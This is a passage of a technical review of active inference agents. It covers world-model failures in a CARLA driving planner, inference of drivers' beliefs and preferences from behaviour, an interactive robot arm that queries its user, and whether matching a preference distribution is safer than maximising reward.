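Kwon and colleagues attribute the 57% fall in separation to the dynamics model, which they think fails to retain information about the obstacle over time. *SmallWorlds* (2025), which tested several world models, lends this some support. It offers gradual loss of information as one plausible reason why some models' errors grow slowly. In contrast, an earlier driving model in CARLA, described in *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023), could go without images for up to 30% of the time with no significant drop in driving performance. But an average driving score depends mostly on following the road, so it could stay high even if the model forgot an occasional obstacle.

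The detector learned only from filtered states, which weakens the evidence. If imagined states encode the same facts in a slightly different form, the detector will misread them even when the obstacle is still there. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that a fixed mismatch would reduce the separation only at the first step. Nearly half of the total loss (1.30 out of 2.78) does occur at that step. The later decline is harder to explain by a fixed mismatch, but the mismatch could grow as the imagined states drift.

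Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, measured this kind of effect in a simulated pair of rooms. He trained a network on real frames to estimate how many steps separate a state from its goal. When he applied it to imagined states, its error rose by 74% with one world model and by only 3% with a more accurate one. Training the network on imagined states as well reduced the 74% increase to 11%. Training the CARLA detector this way would give it a fair test, but would require labels for the true scene at each imagined step, which Kwon and colleagues did not have. The fitted mixture has the same weakness, since it was also fitted to filtered states and was then used to score imagined ones.

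The test also lacks a control for the car's movement, which changes the obstacle's appearance over the 15 steps and may even take the car past it. Running the detector on states filtered from the real frames for those steps would show how much the signal weakens even when the model receives observations.

### The uncertainty term missed the loss

The planner's $G_e$ term might have detected when the model was losing an obstacle, if the five prediction networks had disagreed more in those cases. But its AUC for separating obstacle scenes from clear ones was 0.52 after one imagined step and 0.51 after fifteen, which is no better than guessing. The networks agreed with one another as the obstacle faded, evidently because they had all learned the same mistake.

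*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) suggests how this happens. It studied the same type of world model on four simulated control tasks, with five training runs each. When the model started from unusual states, its imagined trajectories drifted back to familiar regions of the latent space. The networks agree in those regions, so their disagreement soon fell to its normal level while the predicted body positions moved further from the true ones. The model also predicted more reward than the agent would have received, apparently because familiar states were mostly ones where a trained agent was doing well.

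A target fitted to expert data would make this bias worse. In CARLA, the world model and the mixture both learned from expert driving. If imagined states drift towards ordinary driving, they also drift towards states with high probability under the mixture, and a plan that ends in a collision can look like ordinary driving on an empty road. Kwon and colleagues did not test for this drift.

To encourage exploration, the planner subtracts $\beta_e G_e$ from the score it minimises, so it seeks disagreement. If disagreement had risen near obstacles, this term would have drawn the car towards them, though only weakly, because its weight was 0.1. Using disagreement as a warning requires the opposite sign or a separate rule. In *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) use disagreement as a bonus during exploration and also to discard unreliable imagined trajectories.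 They report gains on several benchmarks, including CARLA, so disagreement may catch some errors in that simulator even if it missed this one.

### Separating the target from the prediction

The original mixture ranked real camera images backwards, favoring scenes with obstacles, so it would have misranked even a perfect world model's predictions. The contrastive target with the detector ranked real scenes correctly, so the remaining failure lies somewhere between the filtered state and the chosen action. Kwon and colleagues attribute it mainly to the dynamics model, but the planner could also explain it.

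A preference gap compares different scenes, whereas the planner compares actions within one scene. All 500 candidates start with the same obstacle ahead, and the car will swerve only if the imagined future for swerving scores better than the one for driving straight. A world model could retain the obstacle perfectly and still not predict that steering avoids it. Neither the gap of 133.1 nats nor the AUC of 0.71 measures whether the model predicts this effect of steering.

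The size of the gap may not matter either. At every imagined step, the program rescales the preference scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the candidates. A difference of a hundredth of a nat can therefore influence the choice as much as a difference of a hundred nats. When the candidates score almost the same under the target, the rescaling amplifies noise. Kwon and colleagues left the lane-centre penalty unscaled for this reason.

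The planner may also not look far enough ahead. If one imagined step equals one simulator frame, 15 steps last 0.75 seconds. At 20 metres per second, a highway speed chosen for illustration, the car covers 15 metres in that time. Its imagined path would include the start of a lane change, which takes it away from the expert's usual position, but would seldom reach the clear road beyond the obstacle.

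Giving the planner a perfect simulator, as Alrasheed and colleagues did, is one way to test such explanations. With targets twenty steps away, their planner's success rate was only one percentage point lower with learned predictions than with the simulator, so the score and the short horizon were at fault. Singh instead kept the world model and replaced only the planner's score. Success on distant goals rose from 26% to 98%, although this was in one toy environment with one training run per model.

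The equivalent test in CARLA would run each candidate sequence in the simulator, encode the resulting frames, and score them with the contrastive target. If the car still hit the obstacles, the dynamics model could not be the main cause. Five rounds of 500 sequences, each 15 steps long, would require up to 37,500 simulated frames per decision. That is too slow for driving but manageable for a few dozen decisions near obstacles. A test that needs less computation would take the imagined states the planner already produces and compare the target's scores for swerving and for driving straight on.

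## Inferring beliefs and preferences together from behaviour

A driver who stays 30 metres behind a lorry may dislike being close to it, or may expect it to brake without warning. Kwon and colleagues fitted the CARLA car's target only to the states their experts passed through. Those states would be the same for both kinds of driver, so they can't be used to distinguish the preference from the belief. Prior Preference Learning, from Shin and colleagues, has the same limitation because it learns only what the expert observes next. Inverse active inference treats the demonstrator as an active inference agent and searches for the world model and preference distribution that would make the recorded actions most probable.

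### From actions to a likelihood

Let $\theta_1$ be the parameters of the demonstrator's world model and $\theta_2$ those of the preference distribution. The log-likelihood of the recorded actions is

$$\log L(\theta_1,\theta_2) = \sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid b_t), \qquad \pi(a \mid b) = \frac{e^{-G(b,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{-G(b,a')}}$$

Here $b_t$ is the demonstrator's belief about the state at time $t$, and $G(b,a)$ is the expected free energy of taking action $a$ and then following the best plan. The preferences affect only $G$, while the world model affects both $G$ and the beliefs, since it determines how the demonstrator interprets each observation and what they expect to happen next.

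Wei, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Learning an Active Inference Model of Driver Perception and Control*, fit such a model as follows.

1. Start with a guess for $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$.
2. Run the recorded observations and actions through the guessed world model to get the belief at each moment.
3. Solve the demonstrator's planning problem for these parameters, which gives the probability of every action at every belief.
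4. Add up the log probabilities of the actions the demonstrator actually took.
5. Work out how a small change in each parameter would alter the total, adjust the parameters to increase it, and go back to step 2.

The third step is expensive because every adjustment requires solving a planning problem again.

The probability of the recorded observations depends on the road and the other cars, not on what the driver believes about them, so it is a constant in the likelihood and can be dropped. A world model that is badly wrong about the road therefore doesn't lower the likelihood if it makes the driver's actions look sensible.

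Inverse reinforcement learning usually avoids this freedom by assuming correct beliefs. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes a common two-stage method that fits a dynamics model to the data, freezes it, and then looks for a reward that explains the behaviour, so the reward has to account for anything odd. *Inverse Active Sensing* (Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2020), for example, infers how much weight a decision-maker such as a doctor gives to accuracy, speed and the cost of tests, but takes the reliability of each test and the risk of complications as known. A doctor who stops after one test because she overrates it would therefore look like one who cares little about accuracy.

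### Two drivers who both brake

Suppose braking rules out a crash but causes a delay with a penalty of 1.8 nats. Two drivers differ in their preferences and in their beliefs about the risk of not braking.

| | First driver | Second driver |
|---|---|---|
| Believed probability of a crash | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| How strongly they disprefer a crash | 100 nats | 200 nats |
| Value of braking | 2 nats | 2 nats |
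| Value of braking once told the probability is 0.015 | 1.5 nats | 3 nats |

Both drivers brake at first, since 2 is more than 1.8. After the announcement that the probability is 0.015, only the second does. More footage from before the announcement would not distinguish them. If they follow the $e^{-G}$ rule, which allows occasional lapses, each brakes 55% of the time before the announcement. Afterwards, the first brakes 43% of the time and the second 77%. Any other combination of crash probability and dispreference with a product of 2 nats fits the early footage equally well, including a driver who thinks a crash has a one-in-a-thousand chance and disprefers it by 2,000 nats.

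This matters when someone gives the inferred preference to a machine, because the machine has its own world model. A car that correctly estimates the risk at 0.015 and has the first driver's preference will keep driving where she would have braked.

The problem extends beyond this example. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divided behaviour into a reward and a "planner" that turns the reward into actions. Some trivial planner-reward pairs fit any behaviour perfectly. For example, the person could be fully rational and want to do exactly what they did, or perfectly anti-rational and want the opposite. They proved that choosing the simplest explanation does not exclude such pairs, because the pairs are about as simple as any explanation that fits. Excluding them therefore requires something beyond the behaviour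 itself.

Inverse active inference excludes these pairs by fixing the planner to the $e^{-G}$ rule, but a flexible world model allows similar ones. For example, a driver who wants to crash and believes that the brake pedal speeds the car up will press it at the same moments as a careful driver.

Assuming a particular planner is also risky if the assumption is wrong. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) found that the standard models of behaviour are robust to some kinds of error, but not to a wrong assumption about the environment's dynamics. They later concluded that even mild misspecification can lead to large errors in the inferred reward. In the braking example, the inferred dislike of a crash is 2 nats divided by the assumed probability, so if the researcher assumes a probability ten times too high, the inferred dislike is ten times too low.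 People's estimates of rare dangers could easily be off by that much.

### Drivers who never leave their lane

Ran Wei and several co-authors have applied inverse active inference to human drivers, using drone recordings of highway traffic. The first of these studies, *World Model Learning from Demonstrations with Active Inference* (Wei, Garcia and colleagues, 2023), let the fitted world model depart from reality by any amount, provided that it explained the driving. The model had 30 hidden states and 60 actions. Its observations included the car's own velocity, the distance and relative speed of the car in front, the lane geometry, and looming, which is how fast the car in front grows in the driver's view relative to its current size.

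The fitted agents predicted the drivers' controls with an average error of 0.11 to 0.14 m/s², compared with 0.08 m/s² for the best behavioural cloning network. When the agents drove in 15 held-out scenarios, none hit the car in front, and on average they finished 13 metres from where the human driver had. But some left the lane and never came back, and in the worst case their average distance from the lane centre reached 15 metres.

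The failure can be traced to the fitted world models, which predicted highly variable observations in the states that the agent rated worst. This variability adds to the ambiguity term of the expected free energy. The models also assigned almost no probability to getting from those states back to good ones, so an agent outside its lane expected no action to help and took no action. Wei and colleagues found that the variance did more to make a state undesirable than the state's divergence from the preference distribution.

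This looks like the two-driver problem in a real fit. Human drivers stay in their lanes, and most people would say they prefer to. The fit accounted for this mostly through beliefs, as if the drivers thought their senses would fail outside the lane and they could never return. Experts seldom leave the lane, so the recordings contained little evidence against such beliefs.

The researchers tried rewarding the world model for predicting observations, with a weight of 0.01. This made the predicted controls slightly worse and had no noticeable effect on the driving. Better input features helped more, as agents that received their heading error relative to a point 30 metres ahead and to the car in front strayed less from the lane.

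### Car following with three numbers

Wei, McDonald and colleagues (2023), in *An Active Inference Model of Car Following*, simplified the task and took the accuracy of beliefs more seriously. Their model controls only acceleration, and a separate controller steers. They added a prior that favours world models with accurate predictions, so that the fit maximises

$$\sum_t \big[\log \pi(a_t \mid b_t) + \lambda \log p(o_t \mid \text{history})\big]$$

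with $\lambda = 1$, which worked better than 0.2 or 4. They also penalised large observation variances, the symptom seen in the earlier study.

The data came from a 175-metre stretch of highway in China. After filtering out lane changes and merges, the researchers had 1,254 trajectories averaging 14 seconds, or just under five hours of driving. The model observes the gap to the car in front, the relative speed, and looming. The researchers left out the driver's own speed because networks that receive it tend to repeat recent actions instead of responding to traffic. The model has 20 hidden states and 15 actions, and plans up to three seconds ahead.

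The fitted preference is highest for a gap of 18 metres, with no relative speed and no looming. Wei and colleagues note that this fits a theory that drivers seek situations in which the risk of a crash is manageable and not increasing. The result is plausible, but 18 metres is a compromise across more than a thousand trajectories, and the researchers saw signs that drivers in similar situations acted differently. The model also can't represent a preference for longer gaps at higher speeds, because its inputs don't include absolute speed. The preference is a distribution over the 20 hidden states, and converting it to metres requires the fitted world model, so the figure depends partly on the inferred beliefs.

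The researchers compared the model with the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for acceleration, and with two behavioural cloning networks, one of them recurrent. They trained each model 15 times from different starting points.

| Test | Lanes used in training | Opposite lanes, with faster and sparser traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the driver's next acceleration | Better than all three baselines | Better than the formula, level with both networks |
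| Staying close to the driver's real path in simulation | Better than the formula and the recurrent network, worse than the simple network | Same ranking |
| Hitting the car in front | More often than the formula (0%) and the simple network | No collisions by any model |

The results varied a lot between training runs, and the best runs had a collision rate of at most 1%. The 2025 version of the study claims an advantage over imitation learning on aggregate measures, but it too reports more collisions than with the formula. It also says that the model describes driving only in average conditions.

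Wei and colleagues plotted the model's beliefs over time during one of the crashes. The model began to brake correctly, but about three seconds before impact its beliefs stopped responding to the growing looming signal and its choice of action became less decisive. The recordings contained no crashes, so the model had no state for what it was observing.

They then kept the fitted preference and replaced the learned world model with simple physics, assuming that the car in front holds its speed. This eliminated all the crashes, so the preference was good enough to avoid them and the learned world model had caused them. The test separated target from prediction more cleanly than the CARLA study did.

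But the new combination also strayed far from the human drivers' paths much more often. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the physics model, which leaves out random changes in the lead car's speed. Another possible cause is that the new planner predicted only 0.6 seconds ahead. The fitted beliefs and preferences may also have contained errors that cancelled out, so that replacing only the beliefs exposed the errors in the preferences. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

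The fitted planner also assumes that all uncertainty about the state will vanish after the next step, so it assigns no value to gathering information. Wei and colleagues consider this harmless for car following, where the model nearly always had little uncertainty about the state. In a more complex task, the assumption would misrepresent a driver who slows down to see past a lorry as someone who prefers to go slowly.

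### How far this is from images

The human drivers looked through a windscreen, but the fitted model received three numbers that the researchers had calculated from drone footage. They chose those numbers using decades of research on what drivers attend to. A method that started from dashboard camera footage would have to infer what drivers attend to as well, because a driver's "world model" includes what the driver notices. It would also have to solve a planning problem over learned latent states at every adjustment during fitting, whereas the car-following model needs to plan over only 20 states.

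The 2023 work on robust inverse reinforcement learning by Wei and colleagues partly solves the computational problem. It alternates small updates to the policy with small updates to the reward and the dynamics, which avoids solving the planning problem in full. They applied this to three simulated walking and running bodies with continuous controls, but the agents received body measurements rather than images, and the demonstrators were trained agents. According to the works cited in *Emotion in an active inference model of human driving* (2026), newer active inference models of drivers cover collision avoidance and conflicts over who goes first on a stretch of road. None of the systems described here infers both beliefs and preferences from images.

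### Assuming that the demonstrator is mostly right

An accuracy prior breaks the tie between the two braking drivers, but the solution it favours matches neither. If the true probability of a crash is 0.015, the prior favours a belief of 0.015. Braking must still be worth 2 nats, so the inferred dislike of a crash is about 133 nats, which is a third too high for the first driver and a third too low for the second. The estimate is right only for a driver whose beliefs were accurate, and researchers infer beliefs largely because they suspect that people's beliefs are inaccurate.

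Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the demonstrator has a reasonably accurate world model, and that beliefs and preferences are independent. The second assumption excludes wishful thinking, such as when being late convinces a driver that the lights will stay green.

Wei and colleagues tested the effect of the prior in a five-by-five grid, where the demonstrator walks from one corner to the opposite corner. The reward is the log probability of a target distribution, as in active inference. They fitted the target distribution to 100 trajectories with three settings of $\lambda$ and compared the results with the two-stage method.

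| Method | Probability on the goal corner | On the corner and its two neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| True target | 100% | 100% |
| Two-stage | 36% | 39% |
| Joint fit, $\lambda = 0.001$ | 21% | 39% |
| Joint fit, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 43% | 91% |
| Joint fit, $\lambda = 10$ | 41% | 89% |

With almost no prior, the fitted dynamics often allowed diagonal moves, usually towards the goal, although these are illegal in this grid. The method partly attributed the demonstrator's behaviour to optimism about where each step would lead. A stronger prior removed most of these moves and concentrated the target near the correct corner. But more than half of the probability was still on the wrong cells, even though the demonstrator had no false beliefs and the grid has only 25 cells.

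With the walking and running bodies, one or the other of the two joint methods scored best in six of nine settings, using ten expert trajectories and a larger set of less expert data. Wei and colleagues attribute this to a side effect of a strong prior. The prior ties the dynamics to the data where data exist, but elsewhere the fitted dynamics can make the learner's own actions turn out badly, so the learner avoids unfamiliar situations. This is useful for a robot, but it isn't evidence that the expert was pessimistic about those situations. Wei and colleagues leave to future work the problem of finding suitable priors for biased human demonstrators.

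### Watching the same person elsewhere

Observing a driver in several situations helps separate beliefs from preferences only if the situations affect the two differently. Varying the penalty for delay does not help, since both drivers value braking at 2 nats whatever the penalty. A more dangerous junction may not help either. If both drivers triple their estimates of the risk, braking becomes worth 6 nats to each. They remain indistinguishable as long as the first driver's estimate is twice the second's.

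The two explanations can be told apart when both drivers have the same probability in mind, as they did after the announcement. An experimenter could arrange this in a driving simulator by stating the odds, or by letting people practise until they know them. This still requires an assumption about beliefs, because a nervous driver may not trust the stated odds. But the experimenter can ask participants what they believe, so this assumption is easier to check than one about what strangers on a highway were thinking.

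### An arm that asks its user

A machine that interacts with a person can choose its own questions. Paterson, Stein and colleagues (2026) tested this in simulation in *Active Inference for Interaction-Mediated Control of a High-Dimensional Robotic Arm*. A flat arm with three to six links faces four round objects, two of which are the user's secret targets. The arm succeeds if it touches both targets at once, with any part of its length. The program starts by treating the six possible pairs as equally likely.

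In each cycle, the controller generates 32 or 64 possible movements. A second program, the broker, picks the one whose evaluation would reveal most about the targets and shows it to the user as a preview. The user indicates satisfaction or dissatisfaction, and the broker updates the probability of each pair by Bayes' rule. It then passes the controller the probability $p_k$ that each object is a target, which defines the preference distribution:

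$$\log P^* = -\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{k=1}^{4} p_k\,(1-\phi_k)^2 + \text{constant}$$

where $\phi_k$ is 1 if the arm touches object $k$ and falls towards 0 with distance. The controller plans again with this target, moves the arm briefly, and the cycle repeats.

This avoids part of the two-driver problem. A driver's action depends on what the driver thinks will happen, but a preview shows the user a predicted outcome to judge, so the user's beliefs about how the arm moves matter less.

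Paterson and colleagues ran 144 episodes for each arm with the inferred target and the same number with the true target given directly to the controller.

| Links | Success with true target | Success with inferred target | Broker's top guess correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 67% | 29% |
| 4 | 100% | 77% | 47% |
| 5 | 97% | 72% | 25% |
| 6 | 95% | 78% | 17% |
| All | 97.9% | 73.4% | – |

With six links, the broker did no better than random guessing among the six pairs, which would be right 17% of the time. Yet that arm had the highest success rate with an inferred target. Its successful episodes typically lasted about 50 cycles, with a question in each cycle. Identifying the pair takes 1.79 nats, but by the end of an episode the answers had reduced the broker's uncertainty by an average of only about 0.1 nats.

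The arm probably succeeded anyway because of how the task is scored. Before any answers, every object has a 50% chance of being a target, so the controller tries to touch all four. Touching a non-target carries no penalty, so an arm that touches all four objects completes the task. The same behaviour would be a failure if the non-targets were fragile, like wine glasses. Paterson and colleagues rightly report identifying the targets and completing the task as separate results. But they did not run the arm without feedback, so it is unknown how much of the 73.4% is due to the user's answers.

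The simulated user was also ideal in that it generated its answers from exactly the model the broker used to interpret them. Paterson and colleagues chose this deliberately for a first test, and say it does not establish how the system would cope with a real person. A person would find the previews hard to judge, since each covers at most 0.12 seconds of movement if the planner's time step matches the simulator's. The broker also counts silence as satisfaction, so a user who looks away would appear to approve of every preview.

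## Matching a distribution compared with maximising a reward

An active inference agent's goal is a distribution instead of a reward, whether it comes from a designer, a photograph or a demonstrator. Some researchers see this as a safety advantage. In *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024) describe the framework as a recipe for safe decision-making, partly because they expect it to avoid choices that risk a large loss. There is also an intuitive argument that an agent matching a distribution can stop once its outcomes resemble the target, whereas a reward-maximiser can always gain from a higher score.

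### Turning a reward into a preference and back

Take any reward $r(o)$ and a positive number $\lambda$ that sets its scale, and define

$$P^*(o) = \frac{e^{\lambda r(o)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_o e^{\lambda r(o)}$$

If $Z$ is finite, $P^*$ is a probability distribution, and taking logarithms gives $\log P^*(o) = \lambda r(o) - \log Z$, so the log preference is the rescaled reward plus a constant. Conversely, any $P^*$ defines a reward $r(o) = \log P^*(o)$, which is minus infinity wherever $P^*(o) = 0$.

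With digital images and a bounded reward, $Z$ is finite because there are finitely many possible images. $Z$ can be infinite in an unbounded latent space. For example, a constant reward over such a space has no matching $P^*$, because no distribution can be uniform over an infinite range.

Where the conversion works and episodes have a fixed length, maximising expected log preference is the same as maximising expected reward. Writing the goal as probabilities therefore adds no safety by itself. Any advantage must come from the other terms in the expected free energy.

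### From risk and ambiguity to information

Expanding the KL divergence splits risk into two parts:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}[q(o\mid\pi)\,\|\,P^*(o)] = -\mathrm{H}[q(o\mid\pi)] - \mathbb{E}_{q(o\mid\pi)}[\log P^*(o)]$$

The second part is the extrinsic value with its sign reversed. The first gives the agent credit for varied outcomes. Adding the ambiguity gives

$$G = -\mathbb{E}[\log P^*(o)] - \Big(\mathrm{H}[q(o\mid\pi)] - \mathbb{E}_{q(s\mid\pi)}\big[\mathrm{H}[p(o\mid s)]\big]\Big) = -\mathbb{E}[\log P^*(o)] - I(s;o)$$

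The bracket is the unpredictability of the observations minus the unpredictability that remains once the state is known, which is the definition of mutual information. It also equals the epistemic value, by Bayes' rule. Champion and colleagues prove the same identity in the other direction, starting from information gain.

Variety in observations lowers $G$ only if the observations give the agent information about the state. Random sensor noise also makes observations more varied, but the ambiguity term cancels its effect on $G$. Minimising $G$ is the same as matching $P^*$ only if ambiguity is equal for all the available plans or the designer drops the ambiguity term. Ambiguity is equal if observations are noiseless or if the noise is equally strong everywhere, as with a Gaussian decoder of fixed variance.

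An agent can also match a distribution over states. Champion and colleagues show that risk over states plus ambiguity is an upper bound on $G$ when the target and the model have the same observation probabilities. The version over states follows from the assumption that the agent will reach its preferred states at some future time. They know of no rigorous justification for the version over observations, and leave open whether the two versions lead to different behaviour.

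### Three outcomes

Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the Origin of Information-Seeking Exploration in Probabilistic Objectives for Control*, distinguish maximising the expected log preference from minimising the divergence. They illustrate the difference using a target with two peaks, at 1 and 4. Maximising the expected log preference put all the predicted outcomes in an extremely narrow spike at the target's highest point, while minimising the divergence reproduced both peaks almost exactly.

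This can have drawbacks, as a smaller example shows. A robot's target distribution assigns a probability of 0.7 to a cup in the bin, 0.2 to a cup left on the table and 0.1 to a broken cup. The table lists scores for four plans, in nats.

| Plan | Extrinsic value | Risk | Ambiguity | $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always put the cup in the bin | −0.357 | 0.357 | 0 | 0.357 |
| Produce the outcomes in the proportions 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 | −0.802 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
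| Produce each outcome a third of the time | −1.423 | 0.324 | 0 | 0.324 |
| Scramble the sensor so that it reports the outcomes at random in the target's proportions | −0.802 | 0 | 0.802 | 0.802 |

A reward-maximiser chooses the first plan, which never breaks a cup, but an agent that minimises risk prefers the second, which breaks one in ten. Even the third plan, which breaks one in three, has a lower risk than the first. The last plan matches the target as well as the second does, but its ambiguity gives it the worst $G$.

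People sometimes behave as in the second plan. Millidge and colleagues cite experiments on "probability matching", in which one option wins 90% of the time and the other 10%. Participants choose the worse option about 10% of the time, so they win 82% of the time, compared with 90% if they always chose the better one. Millidge and colleagues suggest that the extra exploration may help in environments that change. That is plausible for a gambler, but it doesn't help the owner of the cups.

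The robot can follow the second plan only if it can act in a way that has a random outcome. If it has three actions and each leads to one known outcome, their risks are 0.357, 1.609 and 2.303 nats. The action that leaves the cup in the bin has the lowest risk, so minimising risk and maximising reward lead to the same action.

The robot can still end up matching the preference distribution, depending on how it turns scores into choices. If it chooses among these three actions in proportion to $e^{-G}$, the probabilities are exactly 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Under this rule, an outcome also becomes more likely when more plans lead to it. If ten different plans broke the cup and only one led to each of the other outcomes, the robot would break it 53% of the time. The two Keio University robots avoid this by always taking the candidate with the lowest score.

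### The scale of the reward

The number $\lambda$ determines how close the agent is to a reward-maximiser. Tripling it in the cup example changes the target to 97.4%, 2.3% and 0.3%. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (Wei, 2024) shows that the agent effectively maximises reward plus $1/\lambda$ times the information gain. Information gain hardly matters when $\lambda$ is large, but it can "distract" the agent from its task when $\lambda$ is small.

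*Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* proves that, as $\lambda$ grows without bound, standard active inference maximises reward one step ahead but not further. In the same limit, a recursive version, which accounts for what the agent will have observed by each later step, maximises reward over any finite horizon. Both results assume that the agent knows the transition probabilities and infers the state exactly.

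Wei offers a reason to add an information bonus even if reward is all that matters. A standard active inference agent plans as if it will observe nothing along the way, so its expected reward leaves out the benefit of acting on what it learns. The bonus partly makes up for this, so on Wei's account it helps the agent earn reward and does not restrain it. Wei bounds how far the agent falls short of the best possible reward-maximiser, and the bound is tighter with the bonus than without it. The proof assumes that every step yields at least 2 nats of information and that the designer has made the reward large enough to outweigh the bonus.

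### What the neural agents compute

None of the neural agents in the earlier sections minimises the risk term alone. *Scaling active inference* (2019) wrote the objective as extrinsic value plus information gain, and the image-sorting agent and the factory controller also include information gain about parameters. The Keio robots combine distance from the goal image with information gain about one level of their latent state. The CARLA car combines a log density with disagreement between networks. Contrastive-AIF adds only a term for variety in its actions, and the planners that measure latent distance to a goal image use that distance alone.

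Ueltzhöffer's MountainCar agent comes closest to matching a distribution, since its goal term is a KL divergence. But the designer fixed the variances of both distributions, so the agent does not match the spread of the preferred distribution.

These agents therefore maximise a reward, usually with an exploration bonus whose size depends on the scale of $P^*$. When the bonus is negligible, as it was for the Keio arm at the higher of the two precisions tested, the agent is in practice a reward-maximiser.

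### The argument from risk aversion

Da Costa and colleagues base their claim about large losses on a simulated T-shaped maze. One top arm pays \$1,000 per time step and the other costs \$1,000. The agent starts in the middle with two moves and doesn't know which arm pays. It can first visit the bottom arm, where a cue shows which one does, and then collect \$1,000. Or it can gamble on a top arm and switch if it was wrong, which earns a total of either \$2,000 or nothing.

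They report that the active inference agent fetches the cue, while an agent that maximises reward plus information gain is indifferent between the cue and the gamble. They attribute the difference to minimising the divergence from preferred states, which they say leads to risk-averse decisions.

Their formula does not support this if the log preference equals the reward in dollars. For each of the two plans, the agent predicts two equally likely sequences of states, depending on which arm pays, so the entropy is $\ln 2$ in both cases. The expected reward is \$1,000 in both cases too. The state determines every observation, so ambiguity is zero throughout. The cue and the gamble therefore tie. (The published caption also reverses the sign of the preferences, which taken literally would send the agent to the losing arm.)

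The tie arises because risk contains the average of the log preference, and a certain \$1,000 has the same average as an even chance of \$2,000 or nothing. The entropy term has the wrong effect, because it lowers the risk of plans with uncertain outcomes. If $P^*$ gives a catastrophe a probability of one in a million, a plan with a 1% chance of catastrophe loses about 0.138 nats of extrinsic value, but the entropy term reduces its risk to only 0.082 nats.

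Da Costa and colleagues point out that a designer can also make a reward-maximiser fetch the cue by scoring the loss as −1,001 and slightly penalising the middle. They object that nobody can say whether −1,001 or −1,005 is right. But a designer who wants an active inference agent to avoid the gamble has to make the same adjustment to $P^*$ and faces the same question.

The other part of their safety case is that users can encode the agent's goals explicitly in the model, which makes its behaviour explainable. This is an advantage when $P^*$ is a short table, but a much weaker one when it is a mixture over 64 latent numbers, as in the CARLA car. That mixture favoured scenes with obstacles, and this only became clear when someone measured it.

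### Two accounts from 2026

Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026), in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, test the parts of the objective one at a time. They define preferences as exponentiated rewards, so their first planner maximises expected reward by minimising cross-entropy. The second, which they call risk-minimising, adds credit for the entropy of the next state given the current state and the action. The third adds terms for ambiguity and for information about the unknown layout. They ran 1,000 episodes in each of three small grid worlds.

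| Planner | Frozen Lake, success | RockSample, average reward | Wumpus World, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising | 54.5% | 1.00 | 5.5% |
| Risk-minimising | 50.0% | 1.00 | 24.0% |
| Full expected free energy | 95.9% | 4.01 | 40.7% |

In Frozen Lake the agent can scan for holes, in RockSample it can check whether a rock is valuable, and in Wumpus World it can sharpen its sense of nearby dangers. The risk-minimising planner did better than the reward-maximiser only in Wumpus World, where moves can slip. When each action has only one possible result, the added entropy is zero and the two planners are identical, as in the cup example. Most of the remaining improvement came from gathering information. In Frozen Lake, the full planner is less likely to fall into a hole because it learns where the holes are, not because its goal is more moderate.

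Nuijten and colleagues also describe a danger in treating preferences as evidence. Planning by ordinary inference assumes the goal was reached and infers what probably happened, so the plan can rely on lucky outcomes that the agent's actions cannot bring about. Their planners include a correction for this. With neither the correction nor the other terms, the success rate in Wumpus World was 1.2%.

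In *Distributional Active Inference*, Akgül, Baykal and colleagues (2026) go further towards ordinary reinforcement learning. They state that the distribution over desired states serves as the reward function, and their derivation reduces the part of the objective that guides action to the expected log preference plus the entropy of the policy. They then set the preference for a whole trajectory proportional to the exponential of its return, the discounted sum of rewards, so the agent maximises expected return. They dropped the entropy term from the deep version because adding noise to the actions worked better.

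"Distributional" in their title refers to the distribution of returns the agent predicts, not to a target it tries to match. The agent learns this distribution but chooses actions by its mean. A designer who wanted caution could instead rank actions by, say, the worst tenth of their predicted returns, which would distinguish the cue from the gamble in the maze. Akgül and colleagues aimed for faster learning. On seven tasks with simulated soft robots, their agent had an average rank of 1.5 for learning speed, against 2.0 for a version without the active inference component. They also tested it on five tasks with camera images, where the goals again came from the environment's reward.

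### When spread restrains an agent

Matching does restrain an agent when every outcome in the target's spread is acceptable. Consider a heating controller whose target is a Gaussian centred on 20°C with a standard deviation of 1°C. If its predictions are also Gaussian with the right mean and variance $v$, its risk is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(v - 1 - \ln v\right)$$

which is zero at $v = 1$. Its extrinsic value contains $-v/2$, which keeps improving until the temperature never varies. Reducing the standard deviation from 1°C to 0.1°C gains a reward-maximiser about 0.5 nats, so it might switch the boiler on and off constantly to get there. The same reduction raises the risk by 1.8 nats, so an agent that minimises risk would leave the temperature alone.

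The spread of $q(o\mid\pi)$ can come from ignorance, because the distribution describes what the agent expects. In the grid example in the first section, an agent with no idea where it would end up had a lower risk than one that was certain it would end up in the wrong cell. An agent can therefore appear to match a broad target by choosing an incautious plan whose consequences it cannot foresee.

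Risk also compares distributions one time step at a time. The CARLA planner's target gave unusual scenes a higher density than ordinary driving. A car that matched its expert's distribution over a whole drive would visit such scenes only as often as the expert did. But at a single time step, if the car is about equally certain where each candidate plan leads, the entropies are equal and risk ranks the plans by log density alone, so the car would still choose the plan that leads to the obstacle.

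Matching is most harmful when a designer gives an outcome low probability because it is bad, since a matching agent will still produce that outcome occasionally. The image-sorting agent's target makes an image with a reward of 1 only 7.4 times as probable as an image with a reward of −1. The published agent sorts well because it doesn't match this target. An agent that did would produce a bad image 12% of the time if there were one image of each kind, and more than 99% of the time if there were a thousand bad images for every good one. The number of bad images makes no difference to a reward-maximiser.

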